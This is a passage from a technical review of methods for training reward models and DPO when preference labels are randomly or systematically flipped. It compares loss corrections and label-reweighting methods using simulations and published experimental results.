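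Responses in comparisons with the same true gap can still differ in ways that don't affect the gap. For example, one may be clearer but less accurate by an offsetting amount. If these differences are equally likely to go either way, the errors caused by shrinkage cancel and don't change the direction of the weights. Luo and colleagues note that plain DPO starts out in the right direction when flips are independent of the features and the set of comparisons is symmetric, but that flips tied to a feature can prevent this. In their simulations with random flips, the unbiased correction reduced the overall error in the weights by about a third but left the error in direction unchanged.

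Without symmetry, even perfectly random flips can reverse a ranking. Suppose the dataset compares A only with C, and the true gap is 2.2. It never compares B with C, but B beats D by 1 and D beats C by 1. A is therefore the best, at 2.2 above C, while B is 2.0 above C. With a fifth of labels flipped, the standard loss puts A 1.05 above C and B 0.57 + 0.57 = 1.14 above C, so it ranks B first, because the one large gap shrinks by more than the two small ones combined. Given enough labels, the mixture and the unbiased correction would both restore the right order.

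*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang et al., 2025) proves that a reward model trained with any of a broad class of losses, including the standard one, ranks every pair of responses correctly as long as most labels on each pair are right. The proof assumes that every pair appears in the data and that the model's scores can match the majority label on all pairs at once. The example with A and B shows what can go wrong when these assumptions fail.

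If only the ranking matters, a developer may not need ε at all. Nishimori and colleagues recommend losses for which ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) is a constant K, such as the sigmoid loss ℓ(d) = σ(−d). Flipping a share ε of the labels turns the expected loss into

(1 − ε) ℓ(d) + ε ℓ(−d) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(d) + εK

which has its minimum in the same place for any ε below one half. The mixture loss approaches the sigmoid loss, apart from a constant and a scale factor, as ε approaches one half. The price is that these losses can't recover the size of the gaps, only their order.

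The same paper extends the argument to error rates that depend on position. Suppose a rater never errs when the better answer is on the left but errs 40% of the time when it is on the right. If the developer shuffles the positions, these errors are equivalent to random errors at a rate of 20%, because the reward model's input doesn't include position and the two rates average out. Nishimori and colleagues also describe an annotator who always favors GPT-4's answers over an older model's. Shuffling wouldn't help if the reward model can detect GPT-4's style in the text, because the error then depends on the responses. They leave such errors to future work.

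### When the scale matters

A developer who generates ten responses and keeps the highest-scoring one needs only the ranking. Accuracy on a clean test set measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. This also depends only on the ranking, so it can't reveal that the scores have shrunk.

Reinforcement learning is different, because it usually trades the score against a penalty for moving away from the original language model. With β as the strength of the penalty, the best achievable model gives each response a probability proportional to

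π_ref × exp(r / β)

where π_ref is the response's original probability and r is its score. At β = 1, a gap of 3 multiplies the odds in favor of the better response by 20. If random flips have shrunk that gap to 1.22, the odds rise only 3.4-fold, and the language model stays closer to where it started. Nishimori and colleagues prove that any score with the right ranking still yields a better model than the original, but their theorem doesn't say how much better.

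Lowering β, which developers tune anyway, can compensate only approximately, because the gaps don't all shrink by the same factor. Setting β to 0.41 restores the effect of a true gap of 3, but a true gap of 0.5 then has the effect of a gap of 0.72. Training would then put too much weight on small improvements relative to large ones.

Adding scores from different reward models is riskier. Suppose one reward model scores safety and another helpfulness, and response A is safer than response B by 2 but less helpful by 1. The sum should favor A by 1. If 30% of the safety labels and 5% of the helpfulness labels are flipped, the standard loss shrinks the safety gap to 0.63 and the helpfulness gap to 0.89, so the sum favors B, even though each reward model still ranks the two responses correctly on its own criterion. Safety has lost influence only because its labels were noisier, and retuning β won't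 restore it.

Even with the right ε, large differences in reward are hard to measure. With clean labels, a response that is better by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons, and one that is better by 10 wins practically all of them. About 600 labels on each comparison could reveal that difference. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the rates are 79.6% and 80.0%, and it would take about 40,000 labels on each. Luo and colleagues observe that only close comparisons identify the reward scale, so a developer who needs accurate gaps can't rely on easy ones.

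## What knowing the error rate gains and costs

The mixture loss and the unbiased correction both recover the true gaps between scores when ε is correct and labels are unlimited, but developers have limited labels and an uncertain ε. Luo and colleagues tested the corrections under those conditions, first in simulations with known true scores and then by training a small language model.

### Simulated raters

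Luo and colleagues simulated comparisons with 10 or 50 features, making the true margin a weighted sum of the features. They drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, flipped up to 40% of them at random, and estimated the weights with each loss. The two feature counts, two sample sizes (2,000 or 8,000 comparisons), and three levels of spread in the true margins made 12 settings, and they ran each one 100 times at every flip rate. They kept the labels of a fifth of the comparisons clean and, for each loss, chose the assumed ε that best predicted those labels, rather than using the true flip rate.

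The table shows the relative error, which is the distance between the estimated and true weights divided by the length of the true weights. It reflects mistakes in both direction and scale.

| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Mean, 10–40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (DPO) | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.563 | 0.728 | 0.872 | 0.632 |
| Smoothing (cDPO) | 0.239 | 0.443 | 0.612 | 0.756 | 0.884 | 0.674 |
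| Unbiased (rDPO) | 0.445 | 0.219 | 0.303 | 0.436 | 0.667 | 0.406 |
| Mixture | 0.311 | 0.212 | 0.289 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.385 |

The two corrections cut the error by more than a third, but almost all of the improvement is in the scale of the estimated weights. The average angle between the estimated and true weights was 0.383 radians for the standard loss, 0.383 for the unbiased correction and 0.374 for the mixture. Because the simulated features are symmetric, these angles mean that the estimated weights rank 12.2% of pairs wrongly with the first two losses and 11.9% with the mixture. With clean labels, the figure would have been 4.8%. Random flips worsen the ranking mostly by removing information, which no choice of loss can recover.

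When no labels were flipped, the mixture loss had nearly twice the error of the standard loss, and the unbiased correction had almost three times the error. Luo and colleagues attribute this to assuming a positive flip rate. The candidate rates apparently didn't include zero, where both losses are the same as the standard one. Assuming flips that don't exist exaggerates reward gaps. If a developer sets ε to 0.1 and no label is flipped, the mixture loss turns a true gap of 1 into 1.3 and a gap of 2 into 3.7. If the true gap is 3, the estimate grows without limit.

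So the corrections carry a risk in both directions. If a developer considers it equally likely that 0% or 10% of the labels are flipped, the expected error is 0.263 with the standard loss, 0.262 with the mixture, and 0.332 with the unbiased correction. The first two are about equally good, and the unbiased correction would be a mistake. The case for using it is stronger if the developer is sure that at least 10% of the labels are flipped.

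Luo and colleagues also simulated non-random label flips. In one design, the flips depended on a feature unrelated to quality, and the features were skewed, so the errors pulled the weights in a wrong direction. The weights were off by an average of 0.591 radians with the standard loss, 0.592 with the unbiased correction and 0.571 with the mixture. At a 40% flip rate, every method was off by about one radian, or nearly 60 degrees.

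In another design, raters made mistakes only on easy comparisons, those with a true margin of at least 3.5, and flipped 5% or 10% of all labels. Here the mixture improved the ranking substantially, reducing the angle from 0.150 to 0.093, compared with 0.078 for clean labels. The unbiased correction reduced it only to 0.147. The mixture discounts flips on easy comparisons, while the unbiased correction gives them extra weight. Christiano and colleagues had this kind of careless click in mind, so their choice of the mixture looks sound.

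### Fine-tuning with the true rate

For the language model experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They flipped 0 to 30% of the labels at random and gave rDPO and cDPO the exact share of flipped labels. They also ran two methods that weight each pair separately, PLC-DPO and their own RW-DPO. Each model answered 2,000 prompts, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model compared its answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good. The figures are averages over three runs.

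| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean, 10–30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| cDPO, true rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 |
| rDPO, true rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

The flipped labels lowered DPO's performance by 9.3 points on average, and rDPO recovered about half of that. Smoothing made the results worse, so a developer who knew the exact error rate would have done better to ignore it than to use it for smoothing.

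It's less clear that rDPO learned more about which responses are better. On a clean test set, it picked the preferred response 64.6% of the time, against 65.2% for DPO and 66.2% for smoothing, the reverse of their order by win rate. The win rates instead follow the size of the margins learned with each loss, so rDPO may have won more often mainly because it moved the language model further from its starting point. More training also moves the model further, and with no flips, a second pass through the data raised DPO's win rate from 37.8% to 50%, a much larger gain than rDPO's advantage over DPO. After one pass, rDPO was barely ahead of DPO, at 30.4% against 30.0%, probably because the margins were still so small that the two losses differed by little more than a constant factor.

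All these runs used the same penalty for moving away from the original model, β = 0.01. DPO with a lower β or longer training might have closed some of the gap without knowledge of ε, but the experiment didn't test this.

The 54% for the two methods that weigh each pair isn't all due to correcting flipped labels either. Both beat DPO by 3 to 4 points even when no labels were flipped. They may have corrected errors already present in UltraFeedback, or their weighting may help for some other reason.

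There are other reasons for caution. The added flips were random, but many of real raters' errors are not. Luo and colleagues tested one small model, and the judge was a reward model with its own biases. They also didn't fine-tune with the mixture loss, which was the best of the single-rate losses in their simulations.

### Separate reward models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, tested the mixture loss on both reward models and DPO, and compared it with smoothing and with the unbiased correction of Chowdhury and colleagues. They call their loss unbiased, but it differs from the mixture loss only by a constant that doesn't affect training.

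The reward models were trained on human judgments of chat responses and summaries, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped on top of any existing errors. A language model wrote 20 responses to each prompt, the reward model chose one, and GPT-5 judged whether that response was better than the language model's default response. For DPO, GPT-5 compared the trained model with the original. The table averages the win rates over both datasets and all three flip rates.

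| Loss | Reward model, Llama 3B | Reward model, Qwen 1.7B | DPO, Llama 3B | DPO, Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.5 | 63.9 | 71.4 | 65.9 |
| Smoothing | 75.7 | 65.0 | 70.7 | 63.6 |
| Unbiased | 75.7 | 65.9 | 84.7 | 74.5 |
| Mixture | 79.4 | 70.1 | 85.9 | 79.4 |

The unbiased correction added 13 and 9 points to DPO but only 0.2 and 2 points to the reward models. One would expect this from a correction that restores the scale without changing the ranking, because the scale matters in DPO but not in choosing the best of 20 responses.

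The mixture also helped the reward models, by 4 and 6 points, so it must have improved their rankings. That is more than the simulations with random flips would suggest. The difference may arise because a large neural network can memorize individual flipped labels, which a weighted sum of 50 features can't do, and the mixture reduces the influence of those labels. The gain was largest when many labels were flipped. It was between 3 and 14 points with 40% flipped, and between 0.2 and 4 points with no added flips.

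These results don't isolate the value of knowing ε, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best setting of each method instead of supplying the true error rate. Some of the gain in DPO is possible without knowing the error rate. IPO, a variant of DPO that trains each margin towards a fixed target, averaged 81.8% and 72.0%, close to the unbiased correction.

The win rates also have no error bars, and some vary a lot. On UltraFeedback, the unbiased correction lowered the win rate of a Llama reward model with 8 billion parameters by 5 points and raised that of a Qwen model of the same size by 10. The mixture raised the Llama model's win rate by 4 points and the Qwen model's by 10.

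Wang and colleagues argue that a developer doesn't need the exact error rate, because setting ε too high does no harm. Their proof assumes that people would always prefer the better response if no labels were flipped, which makes the true reward gap infinite and so impossible to exaggerate. Bradley-Terry raters, however, are often split on close calls, and simulations by Luo and colleagues showed that an excessive ε then exaggerates the gaps. The argument is therefore safer for a developer who needs only the ranking of responses.

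A high ε also slows training. At ε = 0.4, the mixture loss's maximum gradient is about a tenth of the standard loss's. Wang and colleagues multiply the loss by a constant to compensate, and with DPO this version worked best at high values of ε.

In another experiment, the two corrections ranked in the opposite order. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on single responses labeled good or bad, and made some responses more likely to be mislabeled than others. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

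| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Unbiased, one rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Mixture, a rate for each response | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Unbiased, a rate for each response | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

A single error rate was wrong for most responses, but it still achieved between a quarter and a half of the improvement over using no rate that came from estimating a rate for each response. The experiment favors separate rates, since Pan and colleagues made the rate of flipped labels vary between responses and used a small set of clean labels to estimate that variation.

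With an error rate for each response, the unbiased correction beat the mixture on all three datasets. This may be because R² depends on the size of the predictions as well as their order, but the training setup was also very different from that of Wang and colleagues. These experiments don't show that either correction is always better. The evidence against smoothing is more consistent. Smoothing improved Wang and colleagues' reward models by at most one point, and it hurt DPO in both groups' experiments.

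Allowing for the wrong kind of error can be worse than allowing for none. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and flipped labels according to response length. When at least 20% of labels were flipped, Dr. DPO, which guards against errors in general without modeling their cause, did worse than plain DPO. The paper's own method, which uses no model of the errors, remained the most accurate.

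### Doing without the rate

Many statistical methods for estimating an average when some of the data may be corrupt require an upper limit on the corrupt share. If the limit is too low, the estimate may be arbitrarily bad, and if it's too high, the guarantee on the estimate's accuracy becomes weak. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, showed how to get nearly the same guarantee without knowing the limit.

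They run the method at many assumed rates, each a fixed fraction of the one before. Every run returns an estimate and a guaranteed maximum error, which together give a range. Suppose that four runs produce the following:

| Assumed rate | Estimate | Maximum error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0 | 4 | −3 to 5 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 1 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 to 5.5 |

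The procedure starts at the highest rate and lowers it as long as all the ranges so far share a point. The first three ranges overlap between 1.6 and 3.6. The fourth lies outside that overlap, so 5% must have been too low, and the procedure returns any point between 1.6 and 3.6.

Suppose the true rate is 20%. The guarantees for 40% and 20% then hold, so the true answer lies in both ranges. The procedure returns a point that lies in every range down to the last one that fits, so that point is in both ranges too. Two points in the 20% range are at most 4 apart, so the error is at most twice what the method would have guaranteed if the developer had known the true rate. Jain and colleagues prove that no rule for combining the runs can guarantee a factor smaller than two. A version that only compares the estimates in pairs is easier to compute but guarantees only a factor of three.

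Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, cites this result to support the view that knowing the corrupt fraction usually doesn't matter much. He notes an exception when the spread of the data is also unknown, and Jain and colleagues give an example. Suppose 90% of the observations are 0 and 10% are 21. Every true value could be 0, with a tenth of the data corrupt, or the data could be clean but spread out. The true average is 0 in the first case and 2.1 in the second. Knowing either the corrupt share or the true spread would be enough to tell which is right. Without either, the two cases look identical, so any estimate must be wrong in at least one of them.

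Reward modeling has a similar problem, because neither the scale of the scores nor ε is known. The construction also needs a guaranteed maximum error for each assumed rate, which nobody has for a large neural network. Jain and colleagues leave its extension to regression, the family of problems closest to reward modeling, as an open question. The amount of computation may also matter, since halving the assumed rate from 50% until it falls below 1% takes seven training runs, while dividing it by 1.1 each time takes more than 40.

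A more practical approach is to train with several values of ε and keep the one whose model best predicts a set of clean labels, as Luo and colleagues did in their simulations. Including zero among the values would guard against correcting for flips that don't exist. The approach requires clean labels instead of a known error rate, and the simulations used 400 or 1,600 of them.

Stating how accurate an estimate is may require knowing the error rate, even when computing the estimate does not. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) proves that, for the average of bell-shaped data with arbitrary corruption, a valid confidence interval must be exponentially wider if the corrupt share is unknown. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, study a milder kind of corruption, which shifts some observations but leaves their measurement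 noise unchanged. Even then, if both the corrupt share and the amount of noise are unknown, the shortest possible interval shrinks no faster than n^(−1/8), where n is the number of observations. Halving its length therefore takes at least 256 times as much data, compared with four times as much for an ordinary interval on uncorrupted data.

These theorems are about averages, not reward models, but they suggest that even if ε isn't needed for training, a developer may need to estimate it to report how far the scores can be trusted.

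### Collecting more labels

A developer could also keep the standard loss and put the effort into collecting more data, since reward models can learn a good deal from poor labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained without added noise scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better response. Replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered the score to 75.7%. About half of the random labels should be correct by chance, so this corresponds to flipping roughly a quarter of all labels.

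*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measured how performance grows with the number of labels. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human raters, and its scores counted as the truth. The researchers trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest true score reached. The improvement grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

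The paper repeated the test with the Bradley-Terry labels, 33.6% of which favored the worse response. The same curve still fitted well, with an R² of about 0.95 to 0.96 instead of 0.99. The paper suggests that noisy labels need more comparisons before the errors average out, but it doesn't measure how many more.

The standard loss already allows for this kind of noise, so the test doesn't show how well extra labels make up for flips on easy comparisons. The paper's theoretical result for noisy labels also relies on comparing each response with many others, which makes its share of wins reliable. In the experiment, as in many real datasets, each response appeared in only one comparison, so errors could average out only through what the model learned from similar responses.

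Adding labels becomes a less effective remedy as a dataset grows. On the fitted curve, going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons adds less than a tenth of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000.

Random flips further increase the number of labels needed. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, a label with flip rate ε carries (1 − 2ε)² as much information about the gap as a clean one. Matching the precision of clean labels takes 1.6 times as many labels at ε = 0.1, 2.8 times as many at 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4. The increase is larger for clearer comparisons. If the better response would win 90% of clean labels, a flip rate of 0.2 multiplies the number needed by about six. These figures assume that the loss includes the correct ε. With the standard loss, extra labels reduce the variance of the estimated gaps but leave them too small.

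## Working out which labels to doubt

The mixture loss and the unbiased correction apply one error rate to every label. A developer would gain more from knowing which labels are wrong, because a wrong label, once reversed, is as useful as a correct one. Several methods try to find the wrong labels using only the preference labels themselves. They train a model on all the labels, then give less weight to the ones that contradict the model's predictions. This can work only if the model has learned the right preferences from the rest of the labels.

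### What a single label can reveal

Even a perfect model of people's preferences couldn't identify every flip. As before, flips don't include ordinary mistakes on close calls. Suppose the true gap between two responses is known, and a label is equally likely to be accurate or flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that the best possible test then misjudges the label with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

where |d| is the size of the true gap. The best test calls a label flipped if it names the worse response. It goes wrong when an honest rater happened to choose the worse response, or when a flip turned such a choice into a label that looks correct. The chance of misjudging a label is 27% at a gap of 1, 12% at 2, 5% at 3 and 0.7% at 5.

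Most labels are usually accurate, which affects the best way to test for flipped ones. At an error rate of 20% and a gap of 1, a label for the worse response is still more likely to be accurate than flipped, so the test with the fewest mistakes calls no label flipped. At a gap of 3, calling every label for the worse response flipped would catch 95% of the flips, and about one in six of these calls would be wrong.

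Finding every flip in a dataset is harder still. Luo and colleagues show that the gaps would have to grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With 20,000 comparisons, every gap would need to be about 10 before a perfect model would misjudge only one label on average. At that gap, an honest rater would choose the worse response once in 22,000 comparisons. Real datasets contain many close calls, so no method can find all their flips from one label per comparison.

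### Fitting, doubting and refitting

RW-DPO, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, estimates a separate weight w for each label, from 1 for full trust to 0 for believing the opposite. The weight takes the place of 1 − ε in the mixture formula:

P(label) = w σ(d) + (1 − w) σ(−d)

The method then alternates between estimating the weights and training the model.

1. Train with ordinary DPO, giving every label a weight of 1.
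2. Compute each label's margin d and divide it by a measure of how widely the margins are spread. The result is a standardized margin z, which is still negative when the model contradicts the label.
3. Keep the weight at 1 for every label with z above −c, where c is a cutoff that the developer chooses. Lower the other weights, with larger reductions for stronger contradictions.
4. Train the model further with the new weights, and return to step 2.

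Margins grow during training, so without standardization, a fixed cutoff would flag more and more labels. The measure of spread uses the median distance from the median margin, which a few extreme margins barely affect.

If nothing discouraged low weights, the best weight for every contradicted label would be 0, and the model could explain away all the evidence against it. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty that grows as a weight falls below 1. On the first pass, the new weight of a label with z below −c works out as

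w = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−|z|))

With c = 1, a label at z = −2 gets a weight of 0.73 and one at z = −3 gets 0.67. No weight can fall below 0.63 on this pass, so the method starts by giving suspicious labels less weight, without reversing any.

Later passes can lower a label's weight further, because the penalty rises less steeply when the weight is already low. A second setting determines the weight at which the penalty stops rising. If that weight is 0.3, a label that stays at z = −3 has weights of 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.24 on successive passes. Its weight then drops to 0, and from then on the model trains on the opposite of the rater's choice. The weight of a label that stays at z = −1.5 settles at 0.71.

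For their language model, Luo and colleagues used c = 0.85 and a penalty that keeps rising until the weight falls to 0.005. With these settings, no weight falls below 0.54. A label at that weight has at most 8% of the influence DPO would give it, but the method never reverses a label.

The labels alone don't determine which side is right, because reversing every label and replacing every weight w by 1 − w would give the same likelihood. RW-DPO treats the majority as correct because it starts from an ordinary DPO fit and penalizes reversals.

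### How many flips the method finds

In simulations where flips occurred only on comparisons with a true gap of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels by giving them a weight below 1. It also flagged 0.8% of the clean labels, and 91% of the labels it flagged had been flipped. When flips could occur at any gap above 1.5, it flagged 70% of the flipped labels, and 83% of the labels it flagged had been flipped.

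It was much less accurate with a real language model. The next table shows the UltraFeedback runs in which Luo and colleagues flipped labels at random. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Labels flipped | Flips flagged | Clean labels flagged | Flagged labels that were flipped | Unflagged labels that were flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 11% | 24% | 8% |
| 20% | 31% | 11% | 40% | 16% |
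| 30% | 30% | 13% | 50% | 26% |

With 20% of labels flipped, deleting every flagged label would only have reduced the error rate from 20% to 16%. Reversing those labels would have made the data worse, since six in ten of them had not been flipped. A label with a 40% chance of being flipped should have a weight of 0.6, so choosing settings that rule out reversals was sensible.

The flags were less accurate because the model was less accurate. On a clean test set, the RW-DPO models picked the preferred response only 61 to 65% of the time, so they would contradict more than a third of correct labels too. UltraFeedback also has errors of its own, so some of the "clean" labels that RW-DPO flagged may have been wrong.

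### Allowing for ties

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, consider three explanations for each label: it is accurate, it is flipped, or neither response is clearly better. Their method standardizes the margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. It then divides each label's weight between the explanations in proportion to

- accurate: a₁ exp(z / τ₁)
- flipped: a₂ exp(−z / τ₁)
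- tie: a₃ exp(−|z| / τ₂)

The constants a₁, a₂ and a₃ set the starting preference for each explanation, and τ₁ and τ₂ set how strongly the margin counts. If all five are 1, the method gives a label at z = 1 a 79% probability of being accurate, 11% of being flipped and 11% of being a tie. At z = −1, the probabilities for accurate and flipped are swapped. Training uses these probabilities as the respective weights on the standard loss, the loss for the opposite label, and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. When no explanation dominates, the method uses ordinary DPO.

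As training pushes most margins above zero, subtracting the average can turn a small positive margin into a negative z. The label then counts as probably flipped, even though the model ranks the two responses the same way the label does. RW-DPO doesn't subtract the average, so it treats a label as doubtful only when the model ranks the responses the other way.

Cho and colleagues checked their method by flipping 20% of labels. The average weight on "flipped" was 0.47 for the flipped labels and 0.20 for the rest. Luo and colleagues got a very different result when they ran the published code. When 10%, 20% and 30% of labels were flipped, the truly flipped labels received 10%, 20% and 30% of the weight that the loss placed on reversed labels, which is no better than choosing labels at random. For RW-DPO, the shares were 26%, 43% and 51%.

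Differences in how the weights were measured could explain the gap. Cho and colleagues appear to have accumulated them over the whole of training, while Luo and colleagues recomputed them from the final model after two passes through the data. By then the model may have memorized many flipped labels, so that its predictions no longer contradicted them. Still, both methods had win rates of about 54% in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, so a high win rate is poor evidence that a method has found the flips.

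The tie option seems to matter less than the option to flip a label. In an ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the tie option lowered the average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip option lowered it to 51.6%. The method's lead over DPO did grow from 8 to 18 points when Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the comparisons with pairs whose responses had equal ratings. But the weight on "flipped" distinguished these ties from other comparisons slightly better than the weight on "tie" did.

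Early in training, a model's disagreement with a rater is not good evidence that the label is wrong, so PLC-DPO begins with plain DPO. Without that initial period and the fallback to DPO, its average win rate was 48.9%, slightly below DPO's. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, extending the initial period from 7% to 30% of training raised the win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. Waiting too long is also risky, because large models eventually memorize wrong labels.

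### Predicting errors from the comparison

A model that contradicts one label has weak evidence that this label is wrong. If it contradicts many labels on long responses, the developer can learn something about long responses in general. FA-DPO, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, uses this kind of pattern. It puts a separate error rate for each comparison into the mixture loss and predicts that rate by logistic regression from

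- the average length of the two responses and the difference in length
- their average log-probability under the language model and the difference
- their average score and the difference

Training alternates between the language model and the regression. If a label's predicted error rate exceeds 50%, the model learns the opposite of that label.

Xu and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, FA-DPO chose the better response in 70.8% of clean test comparisons, compared with 51.9% for DPO. On HH_Golden, where the better responses are easy to recognize, the figures were 98.8% and 58.6%.

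However, the test suited the method, because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a logistic formula based on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses. They flipped every comparison that scored above 0.8. They restricted FA-DPO to the length features so that it couldn't match the formula exactly, but it was still more accurate on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%. This suggests that the larger set of flips followed a pattern that was easy to learn.

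FA-DPO also ignores the direction of every difference between the responses. For example, it uses how much they differ in length, but not whether the rater chose the longer one. It can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes when lengths differ greatly, but not that they are always right when the longer response is better and usually wrong when the shorter one is, because both kinds of comparison have the same features.

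### Discarding a set share

SelectiveRM discards suspicious labels. Pan and colleagues developed it in the paper that contains the Cleanlab estimates, and it works on responses rated one at a time instead of in pairs. A fixed language model first turns each response into a list of numbers, so that similar responses lie close together. The method then compares the label of each response i with the reward model's score for every response j, at a cost of

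(distance between i and j)² + (disagreement between i's label and j's score)

The method matches a share κ of the labels with scores, keeping the overall differences in response and score as small as possible, and trains only on these matches. A label is likely to be matched if the reward model gives a similar score to similar responses. It tends to be left out if the only available matches have a dissimilar response or a conflicting score.

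A general warning is useful here because the error rate indicates how many labels to discard. Pan and colleagues found that the best κ was about 1 − ε. Their method raised R² on clean ratings from 0.09 to 0.31 for HelpSteer and from 0.64 to 0.77 for PKU-SafeRLHF. The language model Qwen2.5-7B was slightly safer when trained on the resulting scores, and its safety score on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

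The method assumes that correct labels agree more with the labels of similar responses than wrong labels do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail when errors resemble a systematic pattern. All these methods rely on some version of it.

### When most raters share a mistake

Suppose 70% of raters always choose the longer response, while the other 30% always choose the better one. They label 1,000 comparisons, with one rater per comparison. The longer response is better in half of them.

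| Comparisons | Labels for the longer response | Labels for the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better (500) | 500, all correct | 0 |
| Shorter response is better (500) | 350, all flipped | 150, all correct |

Overall, 35% of the labels are wrong, but when the shorter response is better, raters wrongly choose the longer one 70% of the time. Even a reward model that can tell these comparisons from the rest will learn to score the longer response 0.85 higher in them.

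The model's predictions then differ from 150 labels, all from the careful raters. Deleting those labels would raise the error rate from 35% to 41%, and reversing them would raise it to 50%. The 350 flipped labels would keep their full weight because they match the model's predictions.

Telling the model the true error rate makes it more confident in the wrong answer. With ε = 0.35, a model trained with the mixture loss can't predict that any response wins more than 65% of its labels, yet the longer response wins 70%. Training keeps widening the reward gap to push the prediction toward that limit, and as the gap grows, the model treats each careful label as almost certainly flipped.

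If only 30% of raters had the bias, the same procedure would work. The shorter response would win 350 of the 500 comparisons in which it is better, and the model would contradict the 150 flipped labels. The procedure depends on most labels being right within each kind of comparison that the model can distinguish. A model that had so far learned to distinguish responses only by length would still go wrong, because the longer response would win 65% of all the labels. The model would contradict the other 350 labels, all of them correct.

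The same arithmetic applies to flattery or a confident tone. Luo and colleagues describe a geometric version in which a minority of labels are flipped, exactly where the true preferences disagree with another set of preferences. DPO then learns something close to the other set, and RW-DPO, which starts from the DPO fit, stays close to it.

The next table shows how the benefit shrinks in their simulations with flips tied to a feature unrelated to quality. It gives the angle between the true and estimated weights.

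| Labels flipped | DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.9° | 13.9° |
| 20% | 24.3° | 21.5° |
| 30% | 37.0° | 35.8° |
| 40% | 58.2° | 58.6° |

RW-DPO helped a little when few labels were flipped and not at all at 40%.

### Tests with systematic errors

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO once length-dependent flips were common. Those flips made shorter responses look better. Dr. DPO gives more weight to labels that the model already fits, so it risks reinforcing such a bias once the model has begun to learn it.

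The paper's own method, GAPO, instead shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin in a batch, then measures how far each label's margin falls. It gives less weight to the labels whose margins fall furthest. Flipped labels were overrepresented in this group, and GAPO's accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing. Its advantage was small when labels were flipped at random. After training Mistral-7B with 20% of labels flipped, GAPO scored 27.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, compared with 27.4% for Dr. DPO.

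In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME, a 2024 method, on simulated robots. RIME keeps labels that are close to the reward model's predictions and reverses labels that are far from them. When a label picks one of two options, RIME's measure of distance equals the standard loss, −ln σ(d), so RIME is another way of doubting labels that the model contradicts.

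A program labeled which movement in each pair had the higher true reward, and Li and colleagues then flipped between 10% and 40% of those labels. The table shows the average reward that robots trained with RIME earned when 30% of the labels were flipped.

| Comparisons with flipped labels | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
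| Different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Nearly equal scores from the reward model | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar movements and nearly equal scores | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Every systematic pattern in the table did more damage than random flips on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but none did on Walker. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and results often varied between runs by 100 points or more, so the smaller differences mean little.

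Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which learn from comparisons without detecting flipped labels. RIME did not rank first in 94% of the cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Li and colleagues conclude that methods without error detection can outperform RIME in most settings.

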